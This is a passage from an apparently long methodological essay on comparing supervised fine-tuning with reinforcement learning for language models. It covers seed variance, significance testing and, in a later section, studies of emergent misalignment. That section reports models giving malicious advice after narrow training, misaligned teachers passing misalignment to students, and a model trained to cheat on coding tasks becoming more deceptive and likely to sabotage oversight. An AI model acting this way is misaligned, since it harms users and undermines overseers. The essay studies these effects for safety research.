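| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| LIMR | RL from the model above | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| s1.1 | SFT from the model above | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 |
| OpenThinker | SFT from the same model | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

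The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-evaluation, OpenRS2 gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024. The standard error of that gain is

√(4.8² + 7.7²) / √10 = 2.9

so the gain is smaller than its own standard error. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is about three times its standard error of 2.6, so sampling is an unlikely explanation. The paper's opening figure makes the case against RL look stronger than this, because it compares the gains with the spread of single evaluations of the starting model. That is the right yardstick for a study that tested its model once, but it is too strict for an average of ten evaluations.

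Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL models overfit to familiar tests, while SFT on reasoning traces generalises better. The RL model LIMR fits this description, as it gained 10.0 points on the 2024 test but lost 0.9 on the newer one. DeepScaleR, also trained with RL, doesn't fit, because it gained almost as much on the newer test (8.0 points) as on the 2024 one (8.3). OpenThinker, an SFT model, gained 18.2 points on the 2024 test and 18.7 on the newer one.

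These results are also poor evidence about SFT and RL as methods. The SFT models imitated solutions from stronger models, and the starting model for OpenRS2 and DeepScaleR had already been through SFT on text from DeepSeek-R1. The SFT and RL models therefore differ in the source of their text and in their starting model, two of the largest confounds. The researchers also tested finished models without retraining any, so the standard deviations leave out variation between training runs.

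### Three runs of one recipe

Researchers have often not measured the variation between identical runs because training is expensive. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) compared RL with a method that trains a model towards an explicitly defined distribution. In the paper's checklist, they explain the lack of error bars by saying "we found the variance across random seeds to be negligible". They add that omitting the comparison across seeds is standard practice when a single run is expensive, although their models had at most about 117 million parameters. Elsewhere, they describe training with one of the RL objectives as very unstable.

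Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did retrain a model and found substantial variation between runs. They used SFT with LoRA to teach a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active for any one token. They ran the same recipe three times, changing only the seed, which set LoRA's starting values and the order of the data. The test questions stayed the same and greedy decoding removed the sampling noise, so nearly all the variation in the table comes from training.

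| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Requested answer line missing | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The researchers put the error bar for a test of this size at ±3.4 points, so anyone relying on it would have missed the larger source of noise.

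The second model's low score may reflect a format failure rather than worse reasoning, because the model often left out the requested answer line. On the logic questions, one change of seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. A small change in how a model tends to answer can therefore move a benchmark score by several points.

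All three trained models consistently reasoned in Greek on Greek questions, while the untrained model never did so on 1,000 of them. Since a share of 100% can't rise further, the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. It stayed between 132 and 152 words across the trained models, compared with a median of 1,010 for the untrained model. One run may be enough to establish a change as large as the switch to Greek, but the share of missing answer lines varied from 3% to 41%, so seed noise has to be measured separately for each outcome.

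After the three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions about data and recipes, all based on gaps smaller than 7.7 points. Noise also weakens findings of no difference. They had compared training examples chosen for their structure with examples chosen at random, and concluded from scores of 69.5 and 69.0 that selection does nothing. With one run per arm and a standard deviation of 4.4, the standard error of that difference is 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points. Selection could therefore raise or lower the score by several points without being detected in this experiment.

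One accuracy effect is better supported because it draws on many runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that had a second phase with ordinary conversations mixed in averaged 66.7. The researchers used a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the same 15 scores would produce a gap at least this large. There are 5,005 ways to choose six models from 15, and the reported p-value of 0.0008 corresponds to four of them.

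However, the 15 models came from earlier work and were trained on several versions of the data. When the researchers exchanged labels only between models trained on the same version, just 16 arrangements were possible. The observed arrangement ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125. The evidence still favours an effect, but it is weaker than the first p-value implies.

### How many seeds are enough?

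If each arm has n runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% power, meaning that nine experiments in ten would find it, Δ must be about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

n ≥ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

Their largest effect from single runs was 6.3 points. With σ = 4.4,

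n ≥ 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² = 10.2

so each arm needs about 11 runs. An effect of 3.2 points needs about 40 per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. They could afford neither. Many of the gaps between SFT and RL in published comparisons are of this size or smaller.

The calculation depends on σ, and three runs give a very poor estimate of it. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per arm would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect at the lower end of that interval, but about 406 would be needed at the upper end.

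The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two of the three scores were almost identical and the third was much lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three fails in this way, but one failure in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If the rate is one in three and a failure lowers the score by 8 points, two runs of the same recipe will differ by about 8 points in 44% of cases. In that case, the failure rate and the typical score of a successful run are more informative than the average.

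### Does RL vary more than SFT?

One reason to expect more variation between seeds in RL than in SFT is that the rollouts a model happens to sample early in RL training affect its updates, which affect the rollouts it samples later. SFT uses a fixed dataset, so chance differences during a run can't change the text the model trains on next. But the dataset itself may depend on chance. If all the seeds of an RFT arm share a single draw of rollouts, as in Chaudhry's study, the spread between seeds leaves out the variation between draws and makes RFT look more stable than it is.

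Direct measurements are scarce. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to answer questions with a search engine, using five seeds for each of three methods.

| Method | Training | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | RL | 40.4 | 0.8 |
| SD-Search | RL with an added distillation loss | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Thinker | SFT on text from a larger model | 42.9 | 0.7 |

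Ma and colleagues say the SFT method is slightly more stable and consider this typical of SFT. The difference is far too small to support a general claim. With five runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 0.8 is about 0.5 to 2.3. One method's standard deviation would have to be about three times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. The SFT model's scores varied no more than either RL model's on any of the seven tests, but these aren't seven independent confirmations because the same five trained models produced all seven results.

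The comparison is also confounded because the two RL methods started from the plain base model, while Thinker started from that model's instruction-tuned version. The paper usually describes Thinker as pure SFT, but one passage places its SFT stage before RL.

The standard deviations differ much more between the two studies. The Greek SFT recipe had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and Thinker 0.7, although both used SFT. The model, the data and the test evidently affect the spread a great deal, so a researcher can't use a standard deviation from another paper, even one that used the same method. In Ma and colleagues' own results, all three methods had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 points on a test with 11,313 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on one with 125.

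### What unequal variation does to a comparison

If RL varies more between runs than SFT in a particular experiment, several common practices become misleading, including reporting only the best run. Suppose that SFT and RL have the same true average, but the standard deviation between runs is 2 points for SFT and 6 for RL. A researcher who reports the best of five runs for each method will, on average, overstate SFT by 2.3 points and RL by 7.0, so RL will appear to lead by 4.7 points.

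Ordinary significance tests can also go wrong. RL runs cost more, so a study might have three of them and nine SFT runs. The correct standard error of the difference is

√(6²/3 + 2²/9) = 3.5

A standard t-test assumes that both methods vary equally between runs, so it pools their variances. The nine stable SFT runs then dominate the estimate, and the standard error comes out too low, at about 2.1, which makes chance differences look significant too often. Welch's t-test avoids this by keeping the two variances separate. The more variable method also needs more runs, which is the opposite of the usual allocation. With 12 runs in total, using nine for RL and three for SFT would reduce the unpooled standard error to 2.3.

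Unequal variation also raises the total number of runs needed. If the standard deviation were 4.4 for SFT and 8.8 for RL, detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 26 runs per arm instead of 11.

The variation between runs matters to a developer choosing a method. A developer who can train only one model may prefer a method with a slightly lower average and few failures, while one who can train five and choose among them on validation problems may benefit from a method that varies more.

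### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes reduce the noise by running both arms with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and analysing the differences within each pair. This helps only if a shared seed tends to move both scores in the same direction. With a standard deviation of 4.4 in each arm, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 6.2 if the two scores are uncorrelated and 4.4 if their correlation is 0.5.

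SFT and RL programs use random numbers for different purposes, so runs with the same seed may have no randomness in common across the two arms. Pairing is more likely to work if the paired runs deliberately share something specific, such as the starting LoRA weights or a random subset of the prompts. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), an image-detection study, similarly notes that its four matched seeds did not make the paired runs identical, because the training images differed.

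The four pairs in that study are also too few for a two-sided sign test to reach the 5% level, which takes at least six. If neither method is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either method, so all four will agree with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. The study also computed 95% intervals by resampling the four differences. Such an interval excludes zero whenever all four have the same sign, which happens by chance at least one time in eight, so the study treats the intervals as descriptions of its own runs.

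### Reporting every run and resampling

With so few runs, the simplest safeguard is to publish every score. An average of 73.8 with a standard deviation of 4.4 doesn't show that two of the Greek models scored about 76 and one scored 69. The list should include runs that crashed or collapsed, since restarting failed RL runs and reporting only the replacements would make RL look better and more stable than it is.

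To estimate the combined uncertainty from training runs and test questions, researchers can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. For a comparison of SFT and RL, it could work as follows.

1. Draw a set of runs at random from each arm, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
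2. Draw a set of test questions in the same way and use it for both arms, because both answered the same questions.
3. Compute the difference between the arms' average scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends a related procedure, which resamples the questions separately for each run and pools all the scores. The pooled interval describes what a single new run might score, so it stays wide however many runs there are. This suits a developer who will train one model. For a researcher who wants to know which method is better on average, the Multi-Bootstrap is more suitable because its interval describes the average over runs and narrows as runs are added.

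Neither procedure can make up for having too few runs. Resampling three runs understates the variance between runs by a third on average. If a recipe fails one time in ten, 73% of experiments with three runs will contain no failed run to resample.

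## Do the same confounds affect comparisons of misaligned behaviour?

Most of the tests described so far measure whether a model can solve a problem. Researchers also want to know whether SFT and RL leave models with different dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it could respond in several ways. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad responses or rewards. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began giving malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on programming answers with security flaws.

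Comparisons of misalignment have all the confounds of comparisons of task scores, and some of them are harder to remove.

### Why bad behaviour is harder to match

In SFT, a developer can train any model on as many bad responses as the experiment needs, whereas RL can only reinforce bad responses that the model already produces. Suppose a grader gives 1 for bad advice and 0 for anything else, and GRPO draws eight rollouts for each of 6,000 prompts. A model that gives bad advice once in 20 tries will produce at least one bad rollout for about 2,020 prompts, but a model that does so once in 1,000 tries will produce one for only about 48. SFT would train either model on 6,000 bad responses. RL can therefore look safer than SFT just because the base model rarely misbehaves. A grader that gives partial credit narrows this difference, because training can then move the model from slightly inaccurate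 advice to very inaccurate advice.

The two methods also give the model different amounts of information. In RL, a grade of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. In SFT, a 200-token written response carries 200 bits if each token resolves one bit of uncertainty, and it conveys tone and attitude to the user as well as errors. If SFT produces the more malicious model, the cause may be the attitude in the written responses rather than the SFT loss.

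### Emergent misalignment under SFT and RL at OpenAI

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with both SFT and reinforcement learning. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each request. They also included programming requests with secure and insecure answers, and trained copies of GPT-4o on each dataset.

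For RL, they trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, in four of the same fields: programming, health, law and car maintenance. A grader based on another model, o1, rewarded inaccurate or insecure responses. In control runs, it rewarded accurate or secure responses instead.

The researchers tested all the models on 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. For each model they called misaligned, the researchers also read a sample of its high-scoring responses.

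Both methods caused misalignment when they encouraged bad responses, but not in the control runs. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with "helpful-only" versions of both models, which OpenAI had trained without safety data. Under SFT, the helpful-only model became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one, but under RL it became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that the initial model's behaviour matters more in on-policy training.

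The RL result is good evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't require bad text from outside the model. The SFT result alone could be explained as copying, since GPT-4o was instructed to write the bad answers and the trained model might have absorbed the character GPT-4o was playing. In RL, the model receives only a score from the grader. Wang and colleagues infer that the model already has some internal representation of a misaligned character, which either kind of training can strengthen. They identified such a feature in GPT-4o and found that artificially strengthening it lowered the SFT loss on all the incorrect advice, which shows how a broad change could help a model fit narrow data.

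### What the OpenAI experiments can compare

The SFT and RL arms differ in much more than the training method.

| Feature | SFT arm | RL arm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| Misalignment of the helpful-only version before training | 7% | 0% |
| Fields | Programming and eight kinds of advice | Programming and three kinds of advice |
| Training prompts | 6,000 per field | 6,000 per field, from an earlier version of the dataset |
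| Author of the responses | GPT-4o | The model in training |
| Feedback | A target for every token | A score from the grader |
| Checkpoint tested | Usually the last | The last within set limits on incoherence |
| Test judge | The same model as the starting model | A different model |

These experiments can't show which method causes more misalignment. Misalignment appeared after far fewer steps of SFT than of RL, but an SFT step isn't equivalent to an RL step, and the models also differed.

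Comparing the two starting models within a single method is much safer, because the prompts and the grader stay the same. But the researchers hypothesize that the starting model matters more under RL than under SFT, and testing that requires comparing the methods. "Helpful-only" also means something different in each arm. OpenAI trained the helpful-only GPT-4o against a reward model to answer every query. It made the helpful-only o3-mini by leaving safety data out of the usual process, and that model still refuses some requests.

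Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% for misalignment before RL, but they may still have differed in how often they gave inaccurate advice on the training prompts. RL depends on that rate, and the misalignment test doesn't measure it. The average reward at the start of training would be more informative, much as pass@k is in mathematics.

The choice of checkpoint could have widened the gap under RL. Misalignment rose during training, but so did incoherence. The researchers therefore tested the last checkpoint at which no more than 5% of responses were garbled or off-topic, and no more than 15% were garbled, off-topic, absurd or refusals. If the safety-trained model refused more often, it would have reached the 15% limit sooner and been tested after less training. One of its four runs, on health advice, also collapsed and never became misaligned. That may be because the model rarely gave bad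 health advice for RL to reinforce, as the hypothesis predicts, or because the run was unstable.

SFT may have made both versions of GPT-4o so misaligned that any effect of the starting model disappeared. Checkpoints from early in SFT would show whether this happened. There is some evidence that a model's earlier training affects how SFT generalises. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained small models from scratch on artificial data in which every question had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. They varied the misaligned answers' share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, aligned the models, and then ran SFT on misaligned answers to one narrow set of questions. As the share increased, the rate of misaligned answers to other questions rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed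 between 15% and 18% on the easiest.

### Learning from a misaligned teacher

Askin and colleagues' main experiments with language models are much better matched than the OpenAI comparison, but they compare SFT with distillation. The researchers first made misaligned teachers by running SFT on harmful responses to one kind of request, such as medical advice. Each student started as a copy of the original, aligned model and trained on 240 benign prompts, with up to five responses to each.

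In the SFT arm, the student imitated the teacher's responses. In off-policy distillation, it trained on the same responses but learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses and the teacher scored each token. The researchers removed any teacher response that a judge model rated below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. All three arms used the same prompts, number of responses, number of steps and search over six learning rates.

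The table shows the share of misaligned responses, averaged over all the teachers and 12 kinds of test prompt.

| Model | Teacher | SFT | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The off-policy arm makes it unlikely that on-policy sampling explains the 11.4-point gap between the SFT and on-policy arms in Llama. It used the same text as SFT and changed only the form of the teacher's feedback, yet it scored 10.1 points higher than SFT. Comparing only the SFT and on-policy arms would not have shown this. Going from off-policy to on-policy distillation changes both the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so the effects of these two changes could still be cancelling each other out.

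None of these arms uses reward-based RL. On-policy distillation takes its feedback from a misaligned model's probabilities, and it can transfer misalignment without misaligned rollouts. When Askin and colleagues removed misaligned responses during on-policy training, keeping 80–85% of the samples, the students became just as misaligned. RL with a grader that rewards misaligned responses would have had little to reinforce in the remaining samples. The transfer rates in the table therefore don't indicate how much misalignment RL would cause.

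### Separating the teacher from the data

In ordinary SFT, a teacher influences the student only through the text it writes, so changing the teacher also changes the training text. In off-policy distillation, a teacher can assign probabilities to text from any source, so researchers can change either the teacher or the text while keeping the other fixed.

Askin and colleagues did this with two Qwen3-14B teachers, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. They kept the prompts fixed and paired each teacher with responses written by either model. The table gives the students' misalignment rates.

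| Teacher | Author of the responses | On medical tutoring | On sports summaries | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical-tutoring model | 65.2% | 25.8% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports-summary model | 61.5% | 26.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical-tutoring model | 5.0% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports-summary model | 8.5% | 24.5% | 16.4% |

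Changing the teacher moved the average by 35 to 40 points, while changing the author of the text moved it by only 1 to 4.

The training prompts mattered much more than the author. In another experiment, Llama students learned from the same teachers using either the 240 varied prompts or the mathematics dataset MATH, which supplied 6.25 times as many examples. The aligned model's misalignment rate was 6.7% before training.

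| Training prompts | SFT | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | 57.6% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MATH | 25.6% | 31.8% | 24.5% |

On-policy distillation transferred 9.6 points more misalignment than SFT on the varied prompts, but 1.1 points less on MATH. A researcher who used only one of these prompt sets could have drawn a conclusion about the methods that the other set doesn't support.

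The researchers also ran off-policy distillation on MATH's own solutions, so the students never saw text written by the teacher. The misalignment rate still reached 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. That difference is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 31.8% for what appears to be the same teacher-written condition. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of request the misalignment spreads to, and the data determine how much of it the student acquires.

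### When the test resembles one arm's training

The choice of test prompts can also favour one arm. When each teacher wrote its own data, the students of the two Qwen teachers look almost equally misaligned on sports summaries, at 25.8% and 24.5%, but the rates on medical tutoring are 65.2% and 8.5%.

Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models directly on harmful responses. Their prompts combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. In the artificial data, where they could define similarity exactly, the rate of misaligned answers rose by an average of 37 percentage points across subjects on the training task, and by 0 to 5 points on tasks with a different structure. Some prompts also give more opportunity for harm than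 others. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but dangerous answer, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage usually doesn't.

About 23% of the 44 prompts in the OpenAI test concern health, and another 16% ask for something unethical. The test therefore resembles bad health advice more than it resembles insecure code. Wang and colleagues found less misalignment after SFT on insecure code than after SFT on bad advice. They attribute this to how they generated the data and to the models often answering with code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned. The mismatch between the insecure-code training and the test could also contribute. For the same reason, comparing SFT's average over nine fields with RL's average over four would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the fields.

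Using the same training prompts in both arms only partly solves this problem. If the supervised responses to a request give detailed instructions, while the RL model learns to earn its reward with a short false reassurance, the two models have been trained on different tasks.

### Benign controls

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when all the training responses are good. Researchers can measure this effect by training a control on the same prompts with good responses, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They ran SFT on eight models with 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data, since bad medical advice from a model trained to give it isn't an emergent effect.

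They measured each change relative to how much worse the model could have become:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of deception rises from 0.5 to 0.75 has a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 for models trained on bad responses and −0.023 for the controls. This difference is strong evidence that the content of the responses caused most of the effect.

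The controls didn't stay at zero for every behaviour. Training on good responses made them less deceptive, with an average shift of −0.114. Deception after training on the bad datasets was therefore 0.429 higher than in the starting model but 0.543 higher than in the controls.

Ministral-3-14B became much more misaligned when the researchers trained it on secure code, a control dataset. Its average shift was 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, sharing fewer than 5% of them. Part of the apparent effect of insecure code on this model may therefore come from training on code in general. The different prompts could also be responsible, as could chance, since each run used only one seed.

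A comparison of SFT with RL needs a benign control for each method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SFT produces a misalignment rate of 30% when the training responses are bad and 12% when they are good, while RL produces 20% and 3%. With bad responses, the rate is ten points higher for SFT than for RL, but using bad responses instead of good ones adds 18 points under SFT and 17 under RL. Most of the ten-point gap would then come from side effects of SFT. Those side effects still matter to a developer, but they aren't evidence that SFT spreads bad behaviour more effectively.

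### Judges, thresholds and incoherent responses

No program can verify malice, so these studies use other models as judges. Domingues and colleagues used two judges, whose agreement with each other was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with a human annotator was only about 0.6. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

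Judges usually give each response a score, and researchers count responses below a chosen cut-off as misaligned. Askin et al. and Domingues et al. both count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, out of 100. The cut-off can determine which method looks worse. Suppose 20% of the SFT model's responses score 5 for alignment, 30% of the RL model's score 25, and the rest score above 80. The RL model then looks more misaligned at a cut-off of 30, but the SFT model does at a cut-off of 20.

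Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results with 15 combinations of cut-offs. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed, and only models with similar scores swapped places. This is reassuring for their benchmark, but they trained every model with SFT. SFT and RL may produce bad responses of different severity, so a comparison between them also needs to be recalculated with different cut-offs.

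Incoherent responses cause a less obvious problem because studies count them differently. Askin and colleagues keep them in the total and count them as not misaligned. Domingues and colleagues leave them out, and Wang and colleagues replace them with new samples, which has nearly the same effect as leaving them out. The table applies both approaches to two invented arms with 100 responses each.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
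|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and coherent | 21 | 25 |
| Aligned and coherent | 49 | 75 |
| Incoherent | 30 | 0 |
| Misaligned share of all responses | 21% | 25% |
| Misaligned share of coherent responses | 30% | 25% |

Arm B looks worse by one measure and arm A by the other. The size of the problem in this example is realistic, since SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's share of coherent responses by an average of 26.5 percentage points in the benchmark. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only items they could score both before and after training, and got almost identical results. Researchers comparing SFT with RL could do the same with items they can score in both arms.

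The way a study counts refusals also affects its measured rate of misalignment. Wang and colleagues resample refusals, whereas Domingues and colleagues count them as aligned when the prompt asks for something harmful. A model that refuses nine harmful requests in ten and complies with the tenth has a misalignment rate of 100% under the first rule and 10% under the second. If a study reports the number of misaligned, aligned, incoherent and refused responses in each arm, readers can calculate either rate.

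Models with the same rate of misalignment can also be misaligned in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on eight standard questions and found that the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions but had become more discriminatory. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on their main test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Equal rates after SFT and RL are therefore weak evidence that the two methods had the same effect.

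### Giving both methods the same graded responses

A better-matched experiment would start every arm from the same model and use the same prompts and training grader. It would do the RL run first and save each rollout with its grade.

| Arm | Training responses | Use of the grades |
|---|---|---|
| RL | The model's own rollouts | Raise or lower the probability of each rollout |
| SFT on saved rollouts | The rollouts from the RL run that the grader scored as bad | Select the targets |
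| SFT on written responses | Bad responses by another model to the same prompts | Select targets with the same distribution of grades |

Each arm would have a benign control that uses the same prompts but rewards or selects good responses. A judge other than the training grader should score the final test, because the RL-trained model may have learned to exploit that grader's mistakes. An arm may show less emergent misalignment only because it learned less of the narrow behaviour, so the researchers should also report how bad each model's responses are on new prompts from the training field. They could match the arms on KL divergence from the base model as well, although that distance may be part of how the methods work.

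If SFT on written responses causes more misalignment than SFT on saved rollouts, the difference comes from the text, since the loss and the grades are the same. If RL differs from SFT on saved rollouts, the cause is how RL uses the responses, including its negative weights and its training on fresh rollouts.

The same set-up could test whether the initial model matters more under on-policy training. Researchers would run RL on a safety-trained model and a helpful-only one, then use SFT to train a fresh copy of the safety-trained model on the helpful-only model's saved rollouts. If that copy becomes as misaligned as a helpful-only copy trained on the same rollouts, safety training probably protected the model under RL by making bad rollouts rare. If it remains less misaligned, safety training must also affect how the model generalises from the bad responses it is trained on.

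## What does a controlled comparison look like in practice?

Chaudhry's study of GRPO and RFT, the source of several earlier examples, controls an unusual number of confounds, and its written record makes the remaining ones easy to find. It extends a GRPO experiment by Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026). In *Learning from Less*, they trained Qwen3-4B on small sets of computer-generated problems and found that a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems could be up to five times as sample-efficient as easy problems alone. They trained no supervised arm, so the benefit might be specific to RL. Chaudhry added RFT to find out, and also asked whether RFT could match GRPO when both had the same prompts.

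### The task and the six arms

Each problem applies a series of operations to a range of whole numbers. One problem starts with the numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and takes the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The six remaining numbers become 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. A program computes every answer, and no test problem has the same structure as a training problem. The OOD test uses wider ranges than training and six to eight steps instead of two to five.

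Bauer and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of ten models solved a problem. Chaudhry instead sampled eight responses per problem from the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and called a problem easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. This ties difficulty to what GRPO can learn from, since it needs both correct and incorrect responses in a group to learn from that group. The easy training set has 100 easy problems, and the mixed set has 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. The curated set contains the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved one to seven times out of eight.

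Each set had one RFT arm and one GRPO arm, with three seeds per arm. All six arms used the same base model, LoRA configuration, prompt wording and 4,352-token response limit. The verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with neither the format bonus nor the penalty for extra steps that Bauer and colleagues had used.

Chaudhry also found a scoring problem before training began. The first verifier required an exact answer line and rejected 3,326 correct answers among 49,600 responses from the base model. Nearly a quarter of the problems it labelled hard had correct answers in another format. A more flexible rule cut the share of responses with no readable answer from 37.1% to 0.9%.

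### Matching one budget unbalances another

On the easy and mixed sets, both methods drew 19,200 rollouts, but the other quantities differed greatly. RFT sampled 192 responses to each of 100 prompts before training, while GRPO sampled eight responses to each of eight prompts at each of 300 steps.

| Arm | Rollouts drawn | Distinct responses used | Passes | Training tokens | Optimiser steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
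| RFT, easy | 19,200 | 13,834 | 8 | 47.2 million | 6,920 |
| GRPO, easy | 19,200 | 19,200 | 1 | 12.4 million | 300 |
| RFT, mixed | 19,200 | 7,961 | 4 | 15.9 million | 1,992 |
| GRPO, mixed | 19,200 | 19,200 | 1 | 23.0 million | 300 |
| RFT, curated | 14,016 | 6,653 | 4 | 13.4 million | 1,664 |
| GRPO, curated | 19,200 | 19,200 | 1 | 20.6 million | 300 |

On the easy set, RFT trained on nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO. The base model solves these problems most of the time, so the filter kept most rollouts, and RFT then made eight passes over them. On the mixed set, the filter kept fewer rollouts, RFT made four passes, and GRPO trained on more tokens. Matching rollouts therefore did not match training tokens, and which method trained on more depended on the problem set.

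Matching tokens on the easy set would have meant about two passes of RFT instead of eight. Chaudhry chose the number of passes by testing three learning rates and three numbers of passes for each prompt set, a total of 27 runs. On validation problems, the eight-pass setting scored 67%, while two listed settings with two passes scored 59% and 61%. With only 100 validation problems, each score has a standard error of almost five points, so the extra passes may not have helped. But matching tokens would have meant discarding the tuned number of passes, and the tuning was meant to make the comparison fair to RFT. Matching the 300 steps would have cut RFT's training even further, because at 16 responses per step it would have gone through only about a third of its dataset.

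The curated pair uses the same prompts but different numbers of responses. RFT still sampled 192 responses for each of the 73 prompts, while GRPO sampled 19,200 in total. RFT would have needed about 263 responses per prompt to match.

### Predictions that could fail

Before the first training run, Chaudhry wrote down the hypotheses, the predictions and a rule for judging the results. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder to present a surprising result as an expected one. Each hypothesis also had a falsifier, a stated result that would count against it.

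| Hypothesis | Falsifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed difficulty helps both methods | It helps GRPO but not RFT | RFT gained 3.7 points and met the criterion; GRPO gained 4.4 and did not |
| Curated prompts let RFT recover much of GRPO's advantage | RFT does no better on curated than on mixed prompts, while GRPO stays well ahead | RFT scored 2.7 points lower on curated prompts |
| GRPO beats RFT on curated prompts | The gap is within seed noise or changes sign on the OOD test | GRPO led by 10.9 points |

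The most useful entry is Chaudhry's failed prediction that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage over RFT on mixed prompts. Curation recovered none of it, perhaps partly because the two RFT arms trained on much the same text. Curation removed 27 prompts but only 1,308 of the 7,961 responses. The two arms also used different learning rates, which is another reason not to conclude that curation does harm.

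The falsifier for mixed difficulty covered a benefit for GRPO alone, but the result that met the criterion was a benefit for RFT alone, and the registered text includes no interpretation of that result. A better set of falsifiers would list every pattern of results and what each would mean.

The record also includes changes to the plan. The first RFT recipe did not train the token that ends a response, and 36% of its validation responses reached the length limit. Chaudhry restarted the search with that token included, which removed a handicap unrelated to the learning method. The registered plan also called for equal sampling budgets for the curated pair, but the rollouts were unequal. The paper acknowledges this separately but omits it from the list of deviations.

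### GRPO's lead and the success criterion

A difference counted as an effect if it met two conditions. It had to exceed twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds on the 300-problem test, and it had to have the same sign on the OOD test. For the curated pair, the standard deviations were 1.06 points for RFT and 1.66 for GRPO, so the threshold was

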